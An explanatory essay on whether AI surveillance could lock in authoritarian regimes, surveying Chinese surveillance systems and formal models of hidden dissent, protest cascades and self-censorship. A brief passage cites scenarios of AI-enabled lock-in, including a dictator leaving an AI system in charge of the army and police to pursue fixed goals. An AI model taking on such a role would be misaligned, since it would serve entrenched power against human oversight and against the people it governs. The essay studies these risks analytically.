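# Could AI surveillance permanently lock in a regime's values and power?

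## The question and the argument behind it

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to identify people, analyze what they say and infer what they may do, based on data from cameras, phones, payments and messages. Authoritarian governments, especially China's, use it to find and discourage political opposition. Some researchers and technologists fear that it could keep such governments in power permanently. Their fear starts from a puzzle about how such governments have fallen.

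At the beginning of 1989 hardly anyone expected the communist regimes of Eastern Europe to collapse. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and students in Prague began to demonstrate little more than a week later. By the end of the month, according to The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did*, protest movements had called a general strike and forced an end to one-party rule in Czechoslovakia. Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) traced the surprise to preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one privately wants because of pressure. Because so many people had hidden their dislike of these governments, everyone, including the discontented, overestimated the governments' strength, and open opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

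A government that could detect hidden discontent early, or frighten people into hiding it for longer, might never face an uprising like those of 1989. This argument can be used to support three claims, each stronger than the last: that surveillance reduces protest, that it prolongs regimes, and that it makes their rule and values permanent. A regime that faces little protest can still fall to a coup, and surveillance could extend a regime's rule by twenty years without making it permanent.

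### How AI surveillance works

The work has three steps: collecting data, identifying the people in it, and interpreting what those people say and do.

Collection is the most mature of these. Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China range from 400 million, cited by the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, to more than 600 million, in Schneier and Penney's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). China also has "grid workers", described in China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). They are typically paid locals who each watch over an assigned patch of a neighbourhood and upload reports through an app. Benson and Goldstein's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the national internet filter. The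 files include plans for a system that gathers each citizen's internet traffic, location and social ties into a single profile.

Identification attaches a name to the data. Face recognition does this for video, and fingerprints and palm prints do it for people in custody or at a checkpoint. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report on a review by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, of some 346,000 Chinese procurement records. For example, the Hong Kong police paid a subsidiary of the French company Thales more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems. The records also include the term "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", where "Non-Han" means outside China's ethnic majority. A name can also come from commercial data. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI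 surveillance dystopia*, points out that anyone in the United States who has once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service may have tied that account to a home address.

For a long time, interpretation was the bottleneck in surveillance. In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said. Computers made surveillance in this sense easy decades ago, but spying still needed somebody to listen or read. Ball, who worked on the Snowden disclosures about the US National Security Agency, recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse, and that when Congress asked for results, the agency could point to only a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terror group. Chinese censorship had the same constraint. The political scientist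 Molly Roberts told Truex that when she and her colleague Jennifer Pan began to study it, large numbers of people were reading posts one by one.

Language models, AI systems that can read and write ordinary language, removed the need for a human reader. They can summarise a conversation, judge its tone, connect it with a travel record and answer an official's question about the result. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, documents how language models are used in China to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance.

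Related models now do something similar for video. Older software offered a few dozen preset searches, such as a number plate or a make of car, but newer software accepts a plain sentence. An officer can ask for two men handing a bag to each other, or for a vehicle that has passed the same spot several times, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Israeli intelligence used such tools to search footage from Tehran's traffic cameras, combined the results with reports from human sources, and worked out when and where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his closest aides on 28 February 2026. He died in the attack on that meeting. China is buying cameras and software with the same kind of written search to watch its own population.

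It is much less clear how well any of this identifies future dissidents. Procurement records show that an agency paid for a system, but patents are only evidence that somebody designed one. A university in Chongqing has designed a tool that scores petitioners, people who bring grievances against officials. As China Media Project describes it, a person counts as high risk after more than three inflammatory posts in a month, a year without steady work, or a week without leaving the house. These rules are crude, and nobody outside knows whether the police use them. The Geedge files end in 2024, when the company was short of advanced chips and was falling back on older methods, so they are a poor guide to what it can do now. The work also still takes many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement whose status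 reports described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The campaign ran AI models locally and still occupied at least hundreds of staff.

### The argument in four premises

The case for permanent rule through AI surveillance has no single canonical statement. Put together from the people who worry about it, it comes to this:

1. Regimes fall because hidden dissent surfaces suddenly.
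2. AI surveillance can find that dissent, or deter people from showing it, before it surfaces.
3. No other route to the regime's fall stays open.
4. This can continue indefinitely, and it preserves the regime's values as well as its rulers.

Premise 1 is a claim about history. Formal models can show that protest could spread suddenly even where a government looks popular, and case histories such as those of 1989 can show that this has happened, but neither can show how common it is. That requires counting how many autocrats lost power in each way, because revolutions are easier to remember than quiet removals by colleagues.

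Premise 2 involves two mechanisms, detection and deterrence. A system has to be accurate to find dissidents, and tests of prediction algorithms are the relevant evidence. It can deter them as long as people believe someone is watching, which surveys and experiments can study. Benson and Goldstein think that the predictions may be weaker than their designers hope, but that even bad ones would spread fear, partly by flagging harmless people. Frightened citizens who keep quiet are still discontented, so a system that only deters leaves in place, or adds to, the hidden discontent that is dangerous according to premise 1. Measurements of protest before and after the police install such systems capture the combined effect of both mechanisms, though they cover years at most.

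The argument depends on premise 3 more than it first appears to. The fewer regimes fall to popular protest, the more other causes of collapse surveillance would have to prevent. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, names three things that have brought down totalitarian regimes: internal resistance, war, and the succession problem, meaning the chance of political change after a dictator dies. A longer list would include coups. The evidence here is the record of how autocrats lose power and the histories of states that watched their people closely and fell anyway. Surveillance may even make one of these causes more likely while making another less likely. After Khamenei's death, the Russian security services switched off parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to seal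 it off from the internet, and the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, warned regional chiefs that similar cameras had helped Iran's enemies locate their victims. But a leader's death does not necessarily bring down the regime. In March the Basij, the paramilitary force the Iranian government relies on for security, was still setting up checkpoints.

There is no direct evidence for premise 4, since no modern autocracy has existed for long enough. The case for it rests on arguments about what future technology would allow, and some of these concern values more than rulers. Schneier and Penney observe that same-sex relationships went from immoral and illegal to accepted because a counterculture could first live differently and show others that morality can change. They argue that if surveillance frightens people out of such experiments, this kind of change stops. They have democracies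 in mind as much as dictatorships. The mechanism would work over decades, so AI surveillance hasn't existed long enough to confirm it or rule it out.

### Durability and lock-in

A regime here means the group in power and the rules by which it holds that power. It can outlast any one leader, as the Soviet regime outlasted Lenin and Stalin. Its durability is its expected lifespan, in years or decades. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to last for an extremely long time.

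Prolonging a regime is very different from locking it in. Suppose a regime's hazard rate, its chance of falling in any given year, is a constant 4%. Its expected life is then about 25 years. If surveillance halves the rate to 2%, the expected life doubles to 50 years, an enormous difference to the people living under it. But the regime's chance of surviving for a thousand years is still only 0.98^1000, or less than two in a billion. To have even odds of lasting that long, it would need to keep its hazard rate at about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, through every war, succession and economic crisis. A finding that AI surveillance greatly prolongs autocracies could therefore be almost no evidence that it can lock them in.

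Lock-in of power also differs from value lock-in, which is lock-in of the aims that power serves. In China, the Communist Party has ruled continuously since 1949, but it abandoned Mao Zedong's programme within two decades of his death. When Mao died in September 1976, the party stood for class struggle, collective farming and state ownership of industry. By the end of 1978 its leaders had made economic modernisation its central task. They then broke up the people's communes, let households farm for themselves and opened coastal zones to foreign investors. A stock exchange opened in Shanghai in 1990, and in 1992 the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its official goal. The party kept political control throughout these changes, and in June 1989 the army crushed the protests in Beijing, killing hundreds of people at the least.

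One aim, the party's monopoly on power, did survive, so any claim of value lock-in has to specify which values it means. Mao's successors made the change from the top, and cameras trained on the population would not have stopped them. Better surveillance of citizens therefore does not solve this difficulty for premise 4.

### Who fears lock-in and who doubts it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent person to fear this outcome. He worries that AI could free rulers from depending on people to carry out their orders. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand more. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least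 as well and as cheaply as a person, could hold to fixed aims over very long periods. 80,000 Hours describes one way this could happen, in which a dictator leaves an AI system in charge of the army and the police with instructions to keep pursuing the dictator's goals, but it puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%.

Most of the doubters study China. Pan and Roberts, in their conversation with Truex, see no reason to assume that a new technology favours governments over citizens, and they expect dissidents to adapt as they have to online censorship. Pan adds that, before language models arrived, China already had mass surveillance and acted pre-emptively against potential protesters. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Truex brought up in the same conversation, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that surveillance creates new grievances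 because some people are wrongly accused. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, see AI as the party's way around a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify, and they expect AI to create new vulnerabilities as it removes old ones.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different technologies and timescales in mind. Pan and Roberts are writing about the cameras and models that Chinese officials can buy today. Caplan is writing about centuries, as are Finnveden and his colleagues, who also consider AI that could take over the work of the state.

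## Models of hidden dissent and sudden protest

The theory behind premise 1, that regimes fall because hidden dissent surfaces suddenly, appeared seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 surprised almost everybody, including the people who led them. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini was telling the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest.

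### Private and public preferences

In Kuran's theory, everyone has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they show to others. Supporting a side in public brings rewards that grow with the number of people on that side. People who pretend to support it feel discomfort at compromising their integrity, and the discomfort grows the further their words are from their beliefs. People in the model ignore their own influence on the outcome because it is so small, and consider only what will happen to them.

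Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for full agreement with the government to 1 for full agreement with the opposition, and let S be the share of the population that the person expects to support the opposition openly. The person sides with the opposition if

O(S) + H(x) > G(1 − S) + H(1 − x)

O and G are the rewards for publicly backing the opposition and the government, and H is the satisfaction of being honest. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so a discontented person will usually switch at some value of S, which is their threshold. People who dislike the government more have lower thresholds.

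In one of Kuran's examples, everybody publicly supports the government. If people came to expect that more than half the population backed the opposition, open support for it would grow by itself to 80%. Below that tipping point, it would die away. Then the opposition finds a way to reward its supporters better, perhaps with foreign money. This lowers the tipping point to 20%, and beyond it open support would now grow to 100%. Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible change minus the jump in expectations needed to start it, so here the potential rises from 0.3 to 0.8. An observer would not notice the rise, because public support for the government is unanimous both before and after.

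In this model, discontent leads to revolution only if something changes what people expect each other to do or what they risk by speaking up. In another example, a fifth of the population fully agrees with the opposition, and still nobody speaks up. Kuran thinks the change in France and Iran was largely an easing of repression. The Shah, for instance, gave the press more freedom and opened military trials of civilians to the public, partly to pre-empt pressure from US President Jimmy Carter.

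The French case also shows how close observation can mislead a government. Before 1789, specialised police forces watched virtually every part of the population. They tolerated small riots because the rioters kept to well-understood rules, such as staying out of certain quarters. The authorities knew much about what people did, but they didn't know that large numbers of people would join a revolt once it seemed safe. This is part of the dictator's dilemma, the idea that repression makes people hide their views and so keeps the ruler from seeing real threats.

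In Kuran's model, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote district, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution. Khomeini put much of his effort into winning over the Shah's soldiers and told his followers not to attack them even under fire. In Petrograd in 1917, the regiments that usually protected the Tsar were at the front, and their inexperienced replacements fell apart when they met the crowds.

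### A hundred people in a square

An older model shows how protest spreads from person to person. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a hundred people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but people differ in how much safety they want and how much they gain from rioting.

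Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, the person with threshold 2 joins those two, and eventually all hundred are rioting. This is a cascade, and the person who broke the window is its first mover.

If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first mover still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the hundred people are the same in both.

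The general rule is short. If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) just below 12.2, about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly all hundred do. The average is the same in both crowds, so a government that knew exactly how discontented people were on average would still not know which crowd it faced.

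The cascade of a hundred is also fragile. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers', the most common result was usually a single rioter. Chance can also prevent a cascade. If crowds of a hundred form at random from a large city with the same even spread of thresholds, 37% will contain no first mover, and just over half will end with one rioter or none. Most first acts of protest don't spread. Kuran makes the same point about Tunisia in Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, noting that tens of people there had set themselves on fire before Mohamed Bouazizi did so and began the Arab Spring.

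### What surveillance does to a cascade

Suppose the police are watching the original hundred people, with thresholds from 0 to 99. If they identify and arrest the person with threshold 0 in advance, nobody else will start a protest.

They could instead leave the first mover alone and remove the twenty people with thresholds 20 to 39. The twenty people with lower thresholds would still protest, but nobody else would join them, because the next most willing person joins only after forty others have.

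The police could instead put up cameras and arrest nobody. The cameras make protest riskier for everyone, which raises every threshold by ten. The most willing person now waits for ten others to protest first, so nobody starts.

The table shows how many outsiders (people the police have neither removed nor frightened) would have to join to restart the cascade.

| What the police do | Locals who protest | Outsiders needed to restart the cascade | Locals who protest after that |
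|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | – | – |
| Arrest the first mover | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Remove thresholds 20 to 39 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Raise every threshold by ten | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The last row matters most for AI surveillance. If ten outsiders act, the person with threshold 10 joins them, then the person with threshold 11, and so on until all hundred locals are in the square. If only nine act, no locals join. Surveillance can therefore prevent a cascade for years without reducing the underlying discontent, and the protest that finally comes can be as large as it would have been without surveillance.

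The outsiders could be marchers from another town or soldiers who change sides. News from abroad could have a similar effect. According to The Nation, East German protesters in 1989 took encouragement from marches in Hungary that spring and from the election victory of the Polish opposition party Solidarity that summer.

Growing discontent also affects detection and deterrence differently. In an angrier crowd, with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, arresting one of the two first movers doesn't prevent a protest, because the other starts it and all 99 remaining people end up protesting. Removing all forty people with thresholds from 20 to 39 doesn't prevent it either, because the forty people with lower thresholds are enough to bring out those who were waiting for forty. But raising every threshold by ten keeps this crowd at home, just as it did the calmer one.

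A government that relies on detection has to catch more people as its subjects become angrier. Deterrence avoids that problem, but if something convinces people that nobody is watching, their thresholds for joining a protest all drop back to their earlier levels at once. Deterrence can also backfire. Granovetter notes that the arrival of a large police force makes rioting riskier for everyone but may also make it more attractive to people of a certain ideology.

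Surveillance can also affect how much people learn about each other. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), a computer simulation of how people form opinions about a political system, found that in societies where people move around less, they underestimate the potential for political change. A state that uses surveillance to restrict travel could benefit from this even if it never identified a dissident.

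How much longer surveillance keeps a regime in power depends on how often incidents occur and how many of them grow into large riots. Granovetter gives the example of a city where each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. The chance of getting through ten incidents without a large riot is 35%. If surveillance cut the risk to 1% per incident, that chance would rise to 90%. Over a hundred incidents at the lower risk, however, it would be only 37%.

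### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt, which the authorities crushed. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) reports that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989, when the people of Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) uses these marches and later ones, a total of 42 demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991, to study how protest grows and fades.

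Estimates of the early turnout come from *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*, both by the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, and from Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. Figures for the second half of October come from the University of Trier's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. The size of the largest march, on 6 November, is uncertain. Lohmann puts it at more than 300,000, and Runde Ecke Leipzig's *November 6, 1989* at up to 500,000.

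| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Chronik der Wende |
| 16 October | 120,000 | University of Trier |
| 23 October | 250,000 | German History in Documents and Images |
| 6 November | over 300,000, or up to 500,000 | Lohmann; Runde Ecke Leipzig |

Turnout quadrupled in the first week and more than tripled in the second, which is roughly the pattern expected in a cascade. Each march showed everyone in the city how many people had been willing to come, and the fixed day and place made it easy to join without an organiser.

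Lohmann sees the marches as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. In Granovetter's model, a bigger crowd matters mainly because it is safer or more rewarding to join. Lohmann argues that the marches also showed people how bad the regime was, which they had known only in part, and that this knowledge undermined the regime. People learn more about the regime from a crowd that is larger than they expected, and less from one made up of well-known dissidents who would have marched anyway.

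In the simple threshold model, people join a protest but never leave, so it can only grow or level off. The model therefore cannot explain why the Leipzig marches shrank once the regime was visibly failing, then revived and faded several more times. Lohmann's explanation is that people had less and less left to reveal by marching.

Protests can shrink for other reasons. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues argue in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (2026) that large protests need both moderates and radicals, and that moderates leave when radicals turn violent. They apply this to the Yellow Vests, the French protest movement of 2018. Social media first helped the movement organise, then helped its radicals coordinate violence. This explanation fits Leipzig less well because the marches there were largely peaceful.

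The rise in turnout is weaker evidence than it looks, because the risk of protesting was changing at the same time. On 25 September the march surprised the police, who did not intervene. On 9 October people feared that the army would attack, but the party leadership held back. Decisions by the party and the Stasi, its secret police, could have lowered everyone's threshold from one Monday to the next, and turnout would then have risen even if the size of the previous crowd had influenced nobody. Tens of thousands of East Germans had also left for the West over the summer, which prompted many of those who stayed to protest openly.

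### When people are unsure how strong the regime is

Kuran's and Granovetter's models leave out whether a protest will succeed, but a small model by Lohmann includes it. In Lohmann's model, ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them protest. Each person gains 1 if the regime falls and has a private loss from protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A person protests if the chance of being the decisive third protester is greater than that loss.

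This model has three solutions. In the first, nobody protests and the regime has no chance of falling. In the second, each person protests with a probability of about 3.6%, and the regime has about a 0.5% chance of falling. In the third, those figures are about 28% and about 57%. The people and their grievances are identical in all three solutions, which differ only in what people expect of each other. The model does not determine which expectations they will have.

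Models called global games deal with this problem by making people slightly unsure of the facts. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, applies the idea to a regime that falls if enough citizens rise against it. Nobody knows exactly how many are enough. Each citizen i receives a signal

xᵢ = θ + a + εᵢ

where θ is the regime's true strength, a is the amount by which propaganda exaggerates it, and εᵢ is an error that differs from person to person.

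The reasoning in a global game starts at the extremes. Someone whose signal suggests that the regime is about to collapse will rebel whatever others do, and someone whose signal suggests that it is invincible will stay home. A person with a slightly less extreme signal expects those at the nearest extreme to act this way, and so makes the same choice. Repeating this step from both ends leads to a single cutoff, and people rebel only if their signal of the regime's strength falls below it. Edmond proves that there is still only one solution when the regime manipulates the signals.

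Citizens in the model know that the regime exaggerates but not by how much, so they cannot subtract the propaganda from what they hear. In a 2007 draft, Edmond found that manipulation can improve a regime's chances even against perfectly rational citizens, provided their signals are precise enough. In the 2011 version, Edmond distinguished the quantity of information citizens have from its reliability. More information helps the regime survive, but more reliable information can hurt it. A given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity, so an information revolution that raised both by the same percentage would make the regime more likely to fall.

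People might stay at home because they think the government is too strong, even if everyone knows that everyone else hates it, so Edmond's model does not depend on hidden discontent. Edmond wrote about propaganda, but a visible network of cameras could have the same effect. It makes the regime look strong whether or not anyone analyses the footage, and it would deter people less if they learned how often the system failed. Surveillance that helps the police break up protests also raises θ, the regime's actual strength.

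In Edmond's model, citizens all decide whether to protest at the same time, so nobody can learn from the size of an earlier crowd. The model therefore poorly describes how the Leipzig marches grew from one Monday to the next, and is better suited to explaining why a country stays quiet.

### Can the models be tested?

Nobody can observe a threshold directly before a protest. Granovetter acknowledged this and suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people joined, but some set of thresholds will fit almost any sequence of events. A real test has to estimate the thresholds in one place and use them to predict what happens in another.

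In 1977, David Dozier tried to predict behavior from estimated thresholds, though for birth control rather than protest. He estimated women's thresholds for adopting it from data on 18 Korean villages, then predicted how many women would adopt it in five others. Granovetter reports that the threshold model did far better than standard methods when personal characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance, so this was not a full prediction. Thresholds would be even harder to estimate for people who have good reason to hide them.

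Kuran's reply to this difficulty is that his theory predicts that revolutions will be unpredictable. *Now out of Never* concludes that they will keep surprising the world because people will keep hiding their preferences. The Arab Spring fits this prediction, but it is weak support for the theory, because revolutions would also be surprising if they depended on accidents, such as a general's illness, even in a country where everyone spoke their mind.

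Kuran's theory differs from others in claiming that people hid their views before a revolution, and most of the evidence for this dates from afterwards. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the Iranian revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, though according to later accounts many privately resented having to. But as Kuran notes, people who served a fallen regime have strong reasons to claim afterwards that they acted under pressure.

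Surveys taken after a revolution have the same weakness. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues questioned 1,300 people in Leipzig about the protests of autumn 1989, and a large percentage said they had believed that their own actions made a difference. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubted that they would have answered the same way if the protests had failed. Opp replied that the surveys still reveal more about the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no data. That may be true, but hindsight could still have affected the answers.

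Experiments can test the assumption that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements* reports an experiment that changed German activists' beliefs about the likely turnout at two right-wing rallies and the counter-rallies, then measured whether they planned to attend. Right-wing activists were less inclined to attend when they expected more of their own side to do so. An experiment in Hong Kong also found that people who expected a bigger protest were less likely to join it. If people stay at home because they think others will protest for them, arresting some protesters could bring out replacements instead of stopping a cascade. Safety in numbers probably matters more where protesters risk prison or death than at a legal rally in Germany, but this is a guess, and such experiments are hardest to run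 in those places.

Simulations can check whether the theory is consistent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into a computer model, which required specifying details he had left open. The refined version produced rare but sweeping cascades, as the theory requires. This shows that Kuran's mechanism could work, but not how often it has brought down a real government.

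The absence of protest in a country is therefore hard to interpret. People may be hiding their discontent, they may be fairly content, or they may be openly discontented but think the regime too strong to challenge. Only some of these situations could lead to a cascade of protest for surveillance to prevent.

Anonymous polls could help to tell them apart. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research ran such polls, usually collecting written answers from more than a thousand people. In 1989 Kuran hoped that better polling might soon allow researchers to track a society's revolutionary potential, but he warned that announcing a high figure could itself set off a revolution or lead the government to prevent one. An AI system that estimated private preferences from people's messages could give the figure to the government alone, which could then act on it without the public learning how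 many people were discontented.

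## Models of a ruler who watches, punishes and learns

In Granovetter's and Kuran's models, people react to a government that doesn't react to them. A real ruler can watch what people do, punish some of it, and change policy according to the results. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models such a ruler. The model could equally describe an employer or a social media company.

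### One person's choice

Each person in the model has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1, which they would express if they faced no punishment. Their boldness is how much they value expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The ruler sets the tolerance, which is the highest level of dissent the ruler lets pass, the severity, which is the size of the punishment, and the surveillance ν, which is the chance of noticing even a completely loyal act.

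If a person expresses dissent at level a, the ruler sees it with probability

ν + (1 − ν) × a

With ν = 0.2, the ruler has a 60% chance of seeing dissent at level 0.5 and is certain to see dissent at level 1. Open defiance is visible even without cameras, so surveillance mainly exposes milder dissent.

The ruler punishes dissent only if it is seen and exceeds the tolerated level. Uniform punishment is the same for every offence, as when a government shuts down the internet for everybody. Proportional punishment is the severity multiplied by the amount of dissent above the tolerated level, much like a speeding fine.

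Suppose someone has a desired dissent of 0.5 and a boldness of 2, and the ruler tolerates dissent up to 0.1. Speaking freely rather than stopping at 0.1 is worth 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 to this person. If punishment is uniform with a severity of 1, the expected punishment for speaking freely under weak surveillance (ν = 0.2) is 0.6, so the person speaks freely. Under perfect surveillance (ν = 1), it rises to 1, so the person limits their dissent to 0.1.

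If punishment is proportional, the best choice can lie in between, because expressing more dissent raises both the risk of detection and the penalty. The table shows how much dissent the same person expresses in three cases.

| Punishment | Weak surveillance | Perfect surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, severity 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Proportional, severity 4 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Proportional, severity 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

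In the last row, the person speaks freely even under perfect surveillance, because they gain 2 from each unit of dissent and lose only 1.

The type of punishment also affects who speaks out. Among equally bold people, uniform punishment silences those with moderate views, while those with the strongest views may defy it. When punishment is proportional and surveillance is imperfect, moderates instead say what they think, while people with stronger views partly censor themselves. Daymude and colleagues compare this with "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese meme that rejected the culture of overwork and stayed largely online, where the stakes were low.

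### A policy that silences everyone

Daymude and colleagues prove that for any population, some policy ends all dissent. Under this policy, the ruler tolerates no dissent, observes everything, and threatens a punishment that deters even the person hardest to silence. The severity of the punishment must exceed anyone's desired dissent multiplied by their boldness if punishment is uniform, or anyone's boldness if it is proportional. For the person in the example, these thresholds are 1 and 2.

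The ruler loses nothing by adopting this policy. In the model, surveillance doesn't hurt the ruler, and punishment does only if the ruler carries it out, which never happens because nobody dissents.

In this model, a ruler can make up for weaker surveillance with a harsher threat. With zero tolerance and proportional punishment, silencing the person in the example takes a severity of just over 2 under perfect surveillance, but 10 when ν is 0.2. If ν is zero, no proportional threat silences them completely. Uniform punishment depends less on surveillance, since a severity just above 2 is enough even when ν is zero.

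The first of the proof's two important conditions is that everyone fully believes the threat. If boldness follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are timid and a few are very bold, the boldest of 100,000 people will typically be about twelve times as bold as the average. A ruler who punishes proportionally must threaten everyone harshly enough to deter that person. The ruler must also seem willing to carry out the threat, and needs enforcers who would obey.

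The second condition is that citizens don't collude. Each person decides alone, and the risk of punishment is the same whether one person dissents or a million do, so the proof leaves out cascades, the main danger to a government in Granovetter's model.

### A ruler who learns by trial and error

A real ruler doesn't know how bold everyone is and may not be able to introduce such an extreme policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated a ruler who starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it. In each round, which stands for a few days or weeks, the ruler makes a small random change to tolerance, severity or surveillance. The ruler keeps the change if it doesn't raise the combined burden of dissent and punishment.

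One simulation had 100,000 people with an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2, under uniform punishment. The ruler began with low tolerance, but its punishments were too weak to enforce it, so everyone said what they wanted. Harsher punishment would have meant punishing most of the population, so the ruler became more tolerant until it allowed everything at about round 250. Tolerance then fell gradually while severity and surveillance rose. People with strong views held back a little at first to stay within the limit, then more as the limit fell. The boldest held out, which caused a spike in punishments at about round 750, but by round 5,000 almost nobody expressed any dissent.

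When average boldness was 8 instead of 2, the ruler didn't find a way to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds. Mild punishments left the ruler worse off and hardly changed what people did, so the ruler kept returning to tolerance. Further simulations of up to 10,000 rounds, or about 27 years if a round lasts a day, gave the same two outcomes. Under proportional punishment, only populations with an average boldness above about 1.2 kept their freedom.

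Daymude and colleagues conclude that people who keep dissenting early on, despite the threat of punishment, may deter a ruler from escalating. They mention Green Dam, filtering software that the Chinese government postponed in 2009 after a public backlash, though it later returned in a modified form. But each person's boldness is fixed in their simulations, which therefore compare bold populations with timid ones and don't directly test whether boldness matters more early than late.

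The result also depends on the ruler being short-sighted. The simulated ruler gives up on harsher policies because the first steps leave the ruler worse off. A ruler who planned ahead, or who had watched a neighbouring government succeed, could accept the early losses or go straight to the policy that silences everyone.

Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) notes that the model also leaves out people who support the authority, and that the researchers have no data to test it with, since nobody can observe what people would have said without the threat. Daymude and colleagues also made a first attempt to model people influencing each other. If people simply move towards the average of their neighbours' views, the few bold dissidents usually become more cautious instead of making others bolder. The researchers think this kind of influence alone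 probably can't explain the large cascades of dissent seen in real life.

### When the opposition has the technology too

Technology that helps a ruler watch people can also help people organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models both effects. In the model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which is action against people before they protest, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. New technology makes both preventive repression and organising easier.

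When the opposition organises more, the government has more reason to repress. But more repression gives the opposition less reason to organise, because its efforts are more likely to fail. Dragu and Lupu find that technological progress leads to more preventive repression and makes that repression more likely to succeed, even though organising has become easier.

This supports the claim that surveillance reduces protest. It also means that a fall in violence against protesters can be a bad sign, since violence also falls when a government prevents protests from happening. However, the model covers the stage before a protest movement exists, so little of it applies to a regime facing a crowd that has already formed.

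### The dictator's dilemma

In Daymude and colleagues' model, a silent population is the best outcome a ruler can have, but the economist Ronald Wintrobe considered it a source of danger. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), he points out that a dictator can't use force or bribery to find out whether people's devotion is genuine. The emperor Nero, for example, was proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities kept sending him the prizes from their music contests, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music, and he left Rome for Greece.

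Wintrobe argued that a more threatening ruler has more reason to feel insecure, because frightened people hide their views. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001), he added that repression alone is therefore not enough, so successful dictators also secure the loyalty of at least some groups.

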